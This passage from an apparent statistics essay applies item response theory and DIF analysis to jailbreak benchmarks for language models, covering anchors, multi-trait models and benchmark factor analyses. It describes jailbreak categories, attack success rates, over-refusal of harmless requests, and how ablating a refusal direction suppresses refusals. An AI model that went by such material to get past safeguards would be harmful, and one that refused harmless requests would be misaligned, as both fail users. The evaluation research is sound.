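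Other methods measure DIF size differently, and their usual limits do not always agree. Cichrová and colleagues kept the ETS limits and used their simulations to adjust the limits for the other measures to match. For logistic regression, a common measure is the improvement in R², which describes how well the equation fits. They lowered its limits for moderate and large DIF from 0.035 and 0.070 to 0.010 and 0.021. The old limits put only 27% of items with uniform DIF in the correct size category, compared with 63% for the new limits and 59% for the Mantel–Haenszel measure.

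Cichrová and colleagues also proposed cutoffs for the area between two groups' curves. In the two-parameter model with uniform DIF, this area equals the difference in difficulty. They multiply it by the item's discrimination to convert it back into logits. A difference in difficulty of 0.5 is therefore negligible on an item with a discrimination of 0.5 (0.25 logits) but large on one with a discrimination of 1.5 (0.75 logits). This adjustment matters for safety benchmarks because their items vary so much in discrimination. However, the smallest sample Cichrová and colleagues simulated was 100, while Xu and colleagues tested ten models in all.

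### Correcting for many tests

An analyst who tests 200 items at the usual 5% level should expect about ten flags even if no item has DIF. The testing organization ACT notes in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* that when the share of flagged items is close to 5%, many of the flags may be false. Stricter limits would remove some false flags, but also some correct ones.

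Kim studied three ways to adjust for multiple tests under four DIF methods in *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning*. The simplest common adjustment is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The encoding item in the Mantel–Haenszel example had a p-value of about 0.0025, which is significant if it is one of four tests (limit 0.0125) but not if it is one of 200 (limit 0.00025). An analyst who wants a list of items to inspect may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false and so misses fewer real shifts.

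None of these corrections fixes poor matching. In some of Cichrová and colleagues' simulations, 5% or 10% of the items had DIF with an area of 1.2, the same size as family B's encoding shift, and the matching score included those items. With samples of 10,000, 44% of the items without DIF were flagged as statistically significant. These false flags were all negligible in size, so a minimum effect size would have removed them.

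### Testing a whole attack category

Testing one item at a time can miss a small weakness that affects many items. Suppose ten encoding items each have a shift of −0.3, which is negligible by the ETS limits. If a family A model has a 50% chance of responding safely to one of these items, an equally robust family B model has a 43% chance. With 80 equally robust models per family, the margin of error on each 7-point gap is about 15 points, so most of the ten tests would not detect the shift. But family B's models give an average of 0.74 fewer safe responses over all ten items. If responses to different items are independent among equally robust models, the margin of error on that total is 0.49, so the bundle of ten items shows clear DIF.

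*A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items* (Shealy and Stout, 1991) presents a test for this situation, now known as SIBTEST. The test requires a set of items that measure only the ability of interest, called the valid subtest. For the encoding question, these could be the direct, role-play and multi-turn items, if the analyst is willing to assume that they work the same way for both families.

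1. Sort the models into bands by their number of safe responses, k, on the valid subtest.
2. In each band, calculate each family's average number of safe responses on the encoding bundle.
3. Adjust these averages for imperfect matching.
4. Subtract family B's adjusted average from family A's in each band, and average the differences over the bands: β̂ = Σ p_k(Ȳ_Ak − Ȳ_Bk), where p_k is the share of all models in band k.
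5. Divide β̂ by its standard error and compare the result with the normal distribution.

The adjustment in step 3 is necessary because a score on a limited number of items depends partly on luck. Suppose that family A averages 14 safe responses on a 20-item valid subtest and family B averages 10, and that 80% of the variation in scores within each family reflects real differences in robustness. If a model from each family scores 12, the best estimate of its underlying score is 14 + 0.8 × (12 − 14) = 12.4 for the family A model and 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 for the family B model. The family A model is probably more robust despite the equal scores, and without an adjustment this difference would be mistaken for DIF. SIBTEST therefore estimates how both families would do on the bundle at the midpoint of the two estimates, 12.0.

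Shealy and Stout tried the procedure in 84 simulated settings with 1,000 to 3,000 examinees per group. On single items, it did about as well as the Mantel–Haenszel test. It also detected moderate bias spread over three items, even though each depended less on the unwanted ability than the single items did. When there was no bias, the false alarm rates of both tests stayed reasonably close to 5%, even when the groups differed in ability by a full standard deviation.

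Small samples are a serious problem for SIBTEST. Cichrová and colleagues found that, with samples of 100, its estimates for single items correlated only 0.16 with the Mantel–Haenszel estimates, and they recommend samples of at least 500. Testing a bundle of items instead of a single item helps, but a dozen models is still a small sample.

Opposite shifts within a bundle can also cancel out, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the strategy-based attacks nearly did. Chalmers (2016) developed measures of DIF for bundles based on the area between the groups' curves. An unsigned area counts every difference as positive, so calculating it for each item can reveal shifts that cancel out in an average. An analyst should check the individual items even when the bundle shows no overall shift.

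### A term for family and category

The analyst can also put the question about categories directly into the item response model. Wallin and Huang describe explanatory item response models, which contain terms for combinations of a respondent's group and an item's properties. For jailbreaks, the equation could be

logit P(safe) = a(θ − b) + δ_fc + u_fi.

Here δ_fc is the shift of family f on attack category c, such as family B's shift on encoding. The term u_fi is the family's additional shift on item i, and the analyst assumes these shifts vary around zero. The δ_fc terms need a reference point, such as a category whose shift is set to zero, because a family's general weakness could otherwise appear as an equal shift in every category.

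The u_fi term matters when the analyst wants to generalize to untested encoding attacks. Suppose that family B's shifts on ten encoding items have a standard deviation of 0.8. The average shift then has a standard error of at least 0.8 / √10 = 0.25, however many models the analyst tests. SIBTEST treats the ten items as the only ones of interest, so it leaves out this uncertainty. A similar term for each model and category would keep the analyst from mistaking one unusual release for a family trait.

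A model like this can also use partial pooling, which moves imprecise estimates toward the general pattern. Suppose the shifts across all families and categories center on zero with a standard deviation of 0.6. An estimated shift of −1.2 with a standard error of 0.4 becomes −1.2 × 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = −0.83. With a standard error of 1.0, it becomes −0.32. Pooling makes the analyst less likely to mistake a few unlucky responses for a weakness, but it also understates a real and exceptional weakness when the data are sparse.

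For a question about attack categories, this model is better than testing items separately because it estimates the quantity the developer wants to know and shows how much that quantity varies within the category. The model also relies on more assumptions. If SIBTEST produces a very different result on the same data, the analyst should find out why before reporting either result.

### Inspecting the flagged items

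ETS asks several people who did not work on the test to review each category C question found after an exam, before anyone receives a score. According to Zieky, outside reviewers also take part. Red-teamers can similarly have someone who did not write the attacks read the responses, check the judge's verdicts and look for anything else the flagged items have in common.

Records of how a model reached its response can also help explain DIF. Wallin and Huang describe studies that use response times and action sequences to interpret DIF in computer-based exams. For an encoding attack, a tester could record whether each model decoded the request, then repeat the comparison among only the models that did. If the gap shrinks, decoding may be part of the explanation, but Wallin and Huang caution that this would not prove that decoding is the cause.

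If a red-teamer confirms that a flagged item is sound, they can keep it and estimate separate parameters for the affected family. The item can then still help measure differences among that family's models, and the red-teamer can report the shift in its parameters as a finding.

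## Can overall robustness be separated from weakness to one kind of attack?

In the four-category example, families A and B differed by 1.0 logits on direct requests, role-play and multi-turn attacks, and by 2.2 on encoding. Subtracting 1.0 for overall robustness left a family shift of −1.2 on encoding. That subtraction was justified only because each family's robustness was given in the example, whereas real responses alone don't determine how much to subtract.

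### Two descriptions of the same data

Take any number c. Add it to the robustness of every model in family B, and subtract a × c from B's family shift on every item. The logit of a safe response becomes

a(θ + c − b) + (δ − ac) = aθ + ac − ab + δ − ac
= a(θ − b) + δ,

which is what it was before. Every predicted probability is unchanged, so no test of fit can favor one version over the other.

Anchoring on encoding instead of the other three categories is equivalent to setting c = −1.2. The table shows family B's robustness and its family shifts under both anchors, with family A's robustness fixed at 1.5.

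| Anchor | B's robustness | Direct request | Role-play | Encoding | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, role-play and multi-turn | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Encoding | −0.7 | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |

In the first row, B is slightly less robust than A and has a specific weakness to encoding. In the second, B is 2.2 logits weaker overall and unusually strong on everything except encoding. For each of the four kinds of item, B's chance of a safe response is exactly the same in both rows.

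Most people would prefer the first row because it needs only one exception. But if the gaps were 1.0 on direct requests and 2.2 on all three kinds of attack, B would be weak to three attack types with direct requests as the anchor, or weak overall but good at refusing direct requests with the attacks as the anchor. The second description now needs only one exception, yet many red-teamers would find the first more natural. A developer might respond to the first by training on attacks and to the second by revising safety training as a whole.

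Testing more models doesn't remove the ambiguity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that it remains even with unlimited test-takers. Their model has at least three items, uniform DIF and a bell curve of ability in each group. This is the only ambiguity in that model, so fixing a single number for each family removes it. Wallin and Huang show that if discrimination can also differ between families, the analyst must fix the unit of the scale as well as its zero point.

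### What every anchor agrees on

The difference between two family shifts is the same under any anchor. In both rows of the table, B's shift on encoding is 1.2 logits below its shift on role-play, because changing the anchor moves both by the same amount. (If the items differ in discrimination, the analyst divides each shift by the item's a before comparing them.)

An analyst can therefore say, without any assumption about anchors, that B's disadvantage is 1.2 logits larger on encoding than on role-play. Wallin and Huang describe methods that test such pairs of items directly. They note that a difference between two items doesn't identify which one works differently for the two groups, and that both items may be shifted by the same amount even if there is no difference between them.

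This is enough for some decisions, such as choosing which attacks to train against, where a developer can rank the gaps and start with the largest. But to call a weakness specific, the analyst has to define B's normal level. Mathematical ability exists apart from the questions in an exam, whereas "overall robustness" is harder to define without saying which requests and attacks it covers. Choosing an anchor for a jailbreak test is therefore partly a decision about what "overall" means.

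### Choosing anchors by their content

The simplest way to fix the scale is to choose some items that should work alike for everyone. In *Anchor methods for DIF detection*, Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2013) show how much the results depend on which items are chosen, using a general knowledge quiz that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran in 2009. Among 9,442 people who had finished school in Germany, they compared those from the state of Hessen with the rest on a question about who sets government policy.

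The policy question showed no significant DIF (p = 0.33) when the anchor was a question about the German voting system. It showed strong DIF (p < 0.001) when the anchor was a question that asked people to find Hessen on a map. It also showed strong DIF when all three remaining questions were the anchor, because the map question was one of them.

Here the content makes the right choice fairly clear, since people who went to school in Hessen have an obvious advantage in finding it. Usually there is no such clear reason. In a later paper, *Anchor Selection Strategies for DIF Analysis*, Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2015) call even expert judgment about anchors unreliable and consider only methods that select anchors from the data.

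### Choosing anchors from the data

One approach is to test each item with all the others as its anchor. This works well if the shifts favoring one family roughly cancel out those favoring the other. Matching models on their total number of safe responses doesn't avoid the problem, because the items in the total then act as the anchor, as Wallin and Huang point out.

Purification tries to improve on this. The analyst starts with all the items, removes those that show DIF, recalculates the scale from the rest, and repeats until the set stops changing. In the four-category example, subtracting the average gap understates the encoding shift but still identifies encoding as the category that shifted. Removing encoding brings the average gap to 1.0 and reveals the true shift of −1.2. But if many items shift in the same direction, the first average may be so far off that the analyst removes items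 without DIF and keeps items with it. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable final set may still contain items with DIF.

The analyst can also start the anchor with a single item and add others that seem free of DIF. *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2025) describes a newer procedure. It uses statistical criteria that weigh fit against complexity, first to find likely DIF items and then to find anchors.

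Another option is the minimum-L1 rule, which makes the total size of the shifts as small as possible by choosing the c that minimizes Σ|δ − ac|. If all items have the same discrimination, this means treating the median gap as the difference in overall robustness. For gaps of 1.0, 1.0, 2.2 and 1.0, the median is 1.0, so encoding is the exception. For gaps of 1.0, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.2, the median is 2.2, so B counts as weak overall but good on direct requests.

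Chen and colleagues proved that, with equal discriminations, this rule finds the correct scale whenever more than half of the items are free of DIF. With unequal discriminations, the rule is guaranteed to work only if a larger share of items is free of DIF. That share is ρ / (1 + ρ), where ρ is the highest discrimination divided by the lowest. If ρ is 2, two-thirds of the items must be free of DIF. With the roughly tenfold variation that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in safety benchmarks, the share would be 91%. The rule can still work with far fewer DIF-free items if the shifts go in both directions, but a red-teamer can't assume that they will.

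The median also depends on the mix of items. Suppose a test has 20 encoding items and five items from each of the other three categories. The median gap is then 2.2, so B's weakness to encoding counts as low overall robustness, even though its models haven't changed. Giving each category equal weight would prevent this, but the result would then depend on how the tester divided attacks into categories.

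*Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) uses the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to choose the scale on which a few items have most of the DIF and the rest have almost none. For the first set of gaps, the index is 0.75 if B is 1.0 logits weaker overall and 0.25 if B is 2.2 logits weaker, so the analyst would choose 1.0.

If two categories have gaps of 1.0 and two have gaps of 2.2, however, both choices give an index of 0.5. The minimum-L1 rule doesn't settle the choice either, since every value from 1.0 to 2.2 gives the same total. Strobl and colleagues recommend plotting the index for all possible scales, because several peaks may indicate clusters of items that measure something besides the main trait. This is useful for jailbreaks because the items come in categories and may well form clusters.

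### Penalties and small differences

The lasso, a method for selecting variables in statistical models, chooses the anchors and estimates the shifts together. The analyst maximizes the fit minus a penalty, λΣ|δ|, which pushes small shifts to exactly zero. The items with zero shifts become the anchors. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum-L1 solution, so the lasso also favors a scale with few or small shifts.

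*Statistical Inference for the Penalized EM Algorithm to Test Differential Item Functioning* (Wang, Liu and Harring, 2023) describes two drawbacks of the lasso. It selects the right items only under a technical condition, and when that condition fails, it can flag items without DIF or miss real DIF, even in large samples. The penalty also biases the estimates, which makes it hard to calculate valid margins of error. The paper proposes a separate test to correct for this.

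Different methods can also disagree about real data. Chen and colleagues looked for DIF between men and women in 1,432 people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Their method flagged 11 of the 23 extraversion questions and the lasso flagged seven, with six in common. Some disagreement is normal because their method is designed to limit the share of false flags, while the lasso is designed to find the best model.

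Under approximate invariance, the analyst assumes that the items' shifts follow a bell curve around zero, usually a narrow one, without requiring any shift to be exactly zero. If the four gaps are equally precise and nothing else is known about robustness, the estimate of B's overall deficit is their average. Alignment, a method for comparing many groups at once, finds the scale that gives the simplest pattern of differences. It could suit a study of many model families, but it also depends on the pattern being simple.

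The next table shows four of these rules applied to both sets of gaps. "Deficit" is how much less robust B is than A overall, and the gaps are listed in the order direct, role-play, encoding and multi-turn.

| Rule | Main assumption | Gaps 1.0, 1.0, 2.2, 1.0 | Gaps 1.0, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests as anchor | Direct requests work alike for both families | Deficit 1.0, encoding shift −1.2 | Deficit 1.0, encoding shift −1.2 |
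| Average shift of zero | Shifts cancel out | Deficit 1.3, encoding shift −0.9 | Deficit 1.9, encoding shift −0.3 |
| Minimum L1 | Most items have no shift | Deficit 1.0, encoding shift −1.2 | Deficit 2.2, encoding shift 0 |
| Gini index | A few items have most of the DIF | Deficit 1.0, encoding shift −1.2 | Deficit 2.2, encoding shift 0 |

The assumption that most items are free of DIF is reasonable for many exams, because experts have worked to make the questions fair, but less so for jailbreaks, which nobody designs to be fair to all model families. A red-teamer who refines an attack against one model may produce items that work especially well on related models. Strobl and colleagues point out that neither this assumption nor the assumption of balance can be tested in advance with real data.

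### How much damage does a bad anchor do?

In their 2013 study, Kopf and colleagues simulated a test of 40 items taken by two groups of 250 to 1,500 people, with shifts of half a logit. Using all other items as the anchor worked well when the shifts balanced. In the hardest setting, 45% of the items had shifts, all favoring the same group. With 1,500 people per group in that setting, purification falsely flagged 31% of the sound items, compared with the intended 5%. A forward method that ranked candidates by testing each item against every other item separately reduced false alarms to 6%, although they reached 24% with some smaller samples.

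When the analyst used a single anchor and that item had DIF, the false alarm rate in the largest samples was 54% or 70%, depending on how the analyst chose the anchor. Larger samples can make this problem worse because they make the artificial shifts easier to detect.

The false alarm rate depended more on the share of bad items in the anchor than on whether it contained any. Two methods whose four-item anchors typically included about one bad item had maximum false alarm rates of 36% and 54%. A third method, whose anchors typically included three bad items when they included any, had a maximum rate of 75%. Kopf and colleagues also found high rates for some anchors with no real DIF, because the selection methods tended to pick items on which the groups differed by chance.

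The 2015 study used shifts of 0.4 logits on 10%, 25% or 40% of the items. When 40% of the items shifted in the same direction, every older method for choosing four anchors, including one with purification, produced far too many false alarms. Kopf and colleagues proposed new methods that did better as samples grew, but these assume that most items are free of DIF.

One-sided shifts are likely in jailbreak tests. If 40% of the items use encoding and one model family is weak to encoding, the test closely resembles the setting where the older methods failed. Jailbreak studies will also rarely have even 250 models per family.

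Chen and colleagues' simulations are more encouraging. They used 25 items, of which 5, 10 or 14 had DIF, and 250 or 500 people per group. Their method kept the average share of false flags below 5% in every setting. In one setting with 14 DIF items and 250 people per group, it had a 94% chance of ranking a random DIF item above a random item without DIF. A conventional test had an 86% chance with one anchor item known to be free of DIF, and a 92% chance with five.

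The 14 shifted items were a majority, but some favored one group and some the other, so the minimum-L1 rule still recovered the correct scale. Chen and colleagues simulated only settings where the rule would work, and they gave the conventional test only anchor items that had not shifted. The simulations therefore show how well the method works when its assumption holds, but not how badly it fails when, for example, most attack items shift against one model family.

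### What could anchor a jailbreak test?

Plain harmful requests, with no attack applied, are the obvious candidates. They define a baseline that is easy to explain. If two model families refuse direct requests equally well, does one fail more often when the request is encoded? The "Resilience Gap" in the MLCommons benchmark uses a similar idea, although it measures the change in percentage points.

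One difficulty is that good models refuse nearly all of these requests, and a predictable response provides little information. On the logit scale, the information in a response is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that it is safe. A response with a 99% chance of being safe carries about one twenty-fifth as much information as one with a 50% chance.

Suppose each family gives 1,000 independent responses to direct requests, and 10 of A's and 20 of B's are unsafe. The estimated gap is 0.70 logits, with a margin of error of ±0.76. Every shift the analyst measures from this anchor includes that error. The same number of responses would give a margin of ±0.18 if failure rates were near 50%.

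This objection is weaker for less robust models. In the earlier MLCommons benchmark, for example, the 39 open models gave unsafe responses to about 20% of direct requests. At that failure rate, a response is still about two-thirds as informative as it would be at 50%. Direct requests can therefore help put many open models on one scale, but they are poor anchors for comparing the most robust closed models.

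The second difficulty is that developers train their models to refuse direct requests, and some may do so more thoroughly than others. Suppose family B starts out 2.2 logits weaker than A on all four categories. Its developer then trains it on direct requests alone, which cuts the gap there by 1.2 logits, to 1.0, and leaves the other three gaps at 2.2. An analyst using direct requests as the anchor would have found no DIF before the training, but would now find weaknesses to role-play, encoding and multi-turn attacks, even though B responds to those attacks just as it did before. Testing more direct requests would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

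An anchor with a few items from each of many kinds of attack seems safer. Most models should resist these items only some of the time, and the items could be built on unpublished base requests that developers are unlikely to have trained on. If 2 of 20 equally weighted anchor items had a shift of −1.2 and the rest had none, B's estimated robustness would be only 0.12 logits too low. ETS treats DIF below 0.43 logits as negligible. The analyst would still have to justify the mix of attacks, because it determines what "overall robustness" means.

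The analyst can repeat the comparison with each category as the anchor in turn. If only encoding has the larger gap, B's encoding shift is −1.2 logits whether the anchor is direct requests, role-play or multi-turn attacks, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on the choice of anchor. If all three kinds of attack have the larger gap, the encoding shift is −1.2 logits with direct requests as the anchor but zero with role-play or multi-turn attacks. The analyst should then report that B's disadvantage is 1.2 logits larger under attack than on direct requests, and not call encoding a specific weakness.

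## Is jailbreak robustness one trait or several?

Choosing an anchor fixes the zero point of the robustness scale but assumes that a single scale can describe robustness. If resistance to role-play and resistance to encoding are separate traits, two models with equal overall scores may differ on each, and that difference can show up as DIF.

Shealy and Stout built their test for item bundles on this idea. They distinguish the target ability, which the testers want to measure, from "nuisance determinants", other abilities that also affect the answers. An item shows DIF if it depends on a nuisance ability and the groups differ in that nuisance ability even among people with the same target ability. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, call this a "perfect storm", because both conditions must hold. In the question about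 tipping a waiter, for example, vocabulary was the nuisance ability, and English learners had less of it than native speakers.

The mathematics is the same for jailbreaks, although a red-teamer would hardly call resistance to encoding a nuisance.

### A model with two traits

The two-trait version of the item response model is

logit P(safe) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d.

Here θ₁ is general robustness and θ₂ is resistance to encoding. The item's discriminations, a₁ and a₂, measure how strongly it depends on each trait, and d is its easiness, so a strong attack has a low d. When a₂ = 0, the formula reduces to the earlier one, with d = −ab. Ackerman and Ma call the model compensatory because a high level of one trait can make up for a low level of the other.

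The encoding item from the four-category example had a difficulty of 0.5 and a family shift of −1.2 for family B. The two-trait model can produce the same numbers without any shift. Let a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = −0.5, and let θ₂ be 0 for every model in family A and −1.2 for every model in family B. At θ₁ = 0.5, a family A model has a logit of 0 and a 50% chance of responding safely, while a family B model has a logit of −1.2 and a 23% chance. An analyst who matches on θ₁ alone finds δ = −1.2, which is a₂ times the difference in θ₂. (If θ₂ also varies within each family, with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over the models shrinks the apparent shift to about −1.0.)

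DIF depends on the difference in θ₂ between models with the same θ₁, which can differ from the difference between the family averages. Suppose families A and B have the same average θ₂, but A averages one logit higher on θ₁. Suppose also that within each family, the two traits have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. A family B model then ranks higher within its family than a family A model with the same θ₁, so it probably has a higher θ₂. The expected difference is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 logits. Encoding items would therefore show DIF against family A, although the two families resist encoding equally well on average.

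### When does a category need its own trait?

A family shift gives all models from one developer the same weakness, while a separate trait can vary among them. The invented numbers below show how far, in logits, each model's results on encoding items are from what its general robustness predicts.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family shift only | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
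| Separate trait | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

Both rows have the same family averages, but in the second, model A3 is more vulnerable to encoding attacks than model B1. Knowing a model's developer therefore isn't enough to predict its weakness.

To tell which row is closer to the truth, an analyst can split the encoding items into two halves with different base requests and calculate the distances for each half. If the models that do worst within their family on one half also do worst on the other, encoding needs its own trait. If the differences within families don't recur, they are probably noise, and a family shift is enough. The analyst should also check that the extra trait improves predictions of responses left out of the fit.

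Matching models on both traits changes what DIF means. Ackerman and Ma found that accounting for the whole set of abilities reduces DIF. But family B's weakness remains, now appearing as a lower average θ₂ instead of in δ, so a developer shouldn't take the disappearance of DIF as good news. Any remaining shift reflects particular encoding items that are harder for B than its resistance to encoding predicts. Ackerman and Ma also show that DIF can remain between groups with identical abilities if they approach the problems differently.

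A category trait takes a lot of data to estimate, since it needs several items per category and enough models to establish how they vary. With a few dozen models, I would be more willing to trust a family shift and treat differences within the family as extra uncertainty.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for separate traits in their eight safety benchmarks. They estimated one ability per benchmark for each model, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with a valid score on every item. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying traits that could produce the correlations between the ability estimates.

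One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. A common index of fit was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, and the usual minimum is 0.95.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity measure, classifier |
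| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so part of the robustness a jailbreak test measures may be a general tendency to refuse. For example, a model family that refuses everything written in cipher would look robust to encoding attacks, even though it would refuse harmless requests in cipher too.

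Models that refuse more harmful requests don't always refuse more harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found almost no correlation (−0.10) between how often they carried out harmful instructions and how often they refused harmless ones. The link between the two may depend on how closely the harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

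The third factor is the least certain. One version of the test for the number of factors kept only two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with one to four traits to the individual items. A second trait improved the log-likelihood of held-out data by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. A criterion that penalizes complexity favored two traits. They conclude that there are at least two traits but can't settle whether there are two or three. They describe the factor names as summaries of which benchmarks go together.

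The scoring method may explain the third factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that use string matching, which looks for stock phrases of refusal. A model that declines in unusual words would lose points on both, so the two scores would correlate because of wording. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so one would expect it to group with HarmBench. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure over-refusal and "safe completion", meaning safe general guidance on a borderline question. String matching can't distinguish safe completion from a harmful answer.

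The scoring method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks written in languages with little training data and measured a success rate of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a language model as judge. Even two capable judges may disagree about harm. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges' scores correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance in borderline responses.

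The appendices to the factor analysis compare numbers of factors and methods of extracting them, but they don't rescore AdvBench or Health-ORSC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released their data, so someone could score both benchmarks with a language model and see whether AdvBench joins HarmBench. Until then, "contextual harm" is weak evidence for a separate safety trait. (Scoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the factor also has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.)

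### How much of this concerns jailbreaks?

Only one of the eight benchmarks, AHB, consists of jailbreaks, and it supplies 676 of the 5,067 items (13%). *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) describes its five techniques, which disguise a harmful request as an exercise such as literary analysis or a theological debate. AHB has no ciphers or multi-turn attacks. The main factor analysis also reduced all five techniques to one score per model, so it could not find separate kinds of resistance to jailbreaks.

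AHB did group with the plain harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which suggests that a shared trait affects both. Results by developer suggest that this trait isn't enough to explain the differences between models. Across 31 models, Galisai and colleagues found that direct requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and rewritten ones 55.14%. Direct requests succeeded about 2.7% of the time against Anthropic's models and about 1.6% against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Rewritten requests succeeded 16.7% of the time against Anthropic's models and 74.1% against Kimi, which made Kimi about 2.7 logits less safe on them. A single trait could produce this pattern only if direct requests barely distinguished robust models from weak ones.

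*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, includes more jailbreaks. It fits a multidimensional item response model to 100 open models' results on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. Without specifying which benchmark measured what, Ai2 found two main dimensions, which it identified as safety and general reasoning. It found the same two each time it repeated the analysis.

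The next table shows how strongly some benchmarks correlate with the two dimensions. It leaves out the signs because safer models have lower values on the safety scale.

| Benchmark | Safety | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakTrigger (jailbreaks) | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| WildJailbreak (mostly jailbreaks) | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Do-Anything-Now (jailbreaks) | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.90 | 0.32 |
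| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.06 | 0.85 |

All three jailbreak sets fall on the same dimension as HarmBench, which supports using one general robustness score as a starting point. But the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak and HarmBench's questions about copyrighted text were more closely related to reasoning than to safety. An analyst who pooled these items with the rest would be matching models partly on reasoning.

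Jailbreak robustness could still be a separate trait if HarmBench and WildJailbreak each correlate 0.90 with safety, because their correlation with each other could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. Including six reasoning benchmarks also makes reasoning likely to emerge as a main dimension, ahead of any finer division among attacks. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, before developers had trained models against many of the attacks now in use.

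For single benchmarks, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension was too few for HarmBench but could not identify the others.

All these analyses have few models relative to the number of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' most complex item-level fits had up to about 25,000 parameters for 134 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods. Models are also less independent than students. Of the 192 models in the safety study, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. If those 36 shared a weakness to one kind of item, it could appear as a trait in a factor analysis, while it would appear as a family shift in a DIF analysis of the same responses.

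### Differences finer than categories

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of 150 small models. They calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.98 for models that shared a pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) and differed only in the order of the later training examples. It was 0.81 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

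The second figure is still high, largely because some prompts are effective against almost every model. That is encouraging for item response theory, which needs the order of item difficulty to be roughly the same across models. But the gap between 0.98 and 0.81 indicates that each run also has its own stable pattern of failures.

Chang and colleagues examined that pattern in 1,212 prompts that combined 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. For each model, they estimated the effect of every template and every request and subtracted both, leaving only the effects specific to each combination. The difference in correlation between the two kinds of pair then rose from 0.21 to 0.53. Models from the same run therefore shared weaknesses to particular combinations of template and request, which even a separate trait for every template would not explain.

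These models had one billion parameters each and nearly all received the same safety data, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial models. The results are still a reason to allow for shifts on individual items, as the u_fi term in the family-and-category equation does.

### One refusal mechanism or several?

Researchers have also looked for the structure of refusal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests. In each chat model they studied, they found one "direction", a pattern in the activations that can be stronger or weaker. Removing it made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

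*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the attack fixed and varied the surrounding context in ways unrelated to safety. The average position of a context's activations along one learned axis correlated with the attack success rate (r = 0.94).

Later work found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. Under some jailbreaks, the model's activations still marked the request as harmful even though the model did not refuse.

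*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Yet strengthening or weakening any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper proposes that all the categories share a common core, and that the features specific to each category mainly affect the style of the refusal.

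None of this determines how many traits a jailbreak test measures, because factor analysis describes differences between models, and a refusal direction is a feature of one model's activations. Every model could have a single refusal direction, yet different attacks might suppress it in different models. If role-play worked on one model and encoding on another, it would take two traits to describe the difference. A model could also have ten refusal mechanisms, but if safety training strengthened all ten together, one trait would be enough to describe how models differ.

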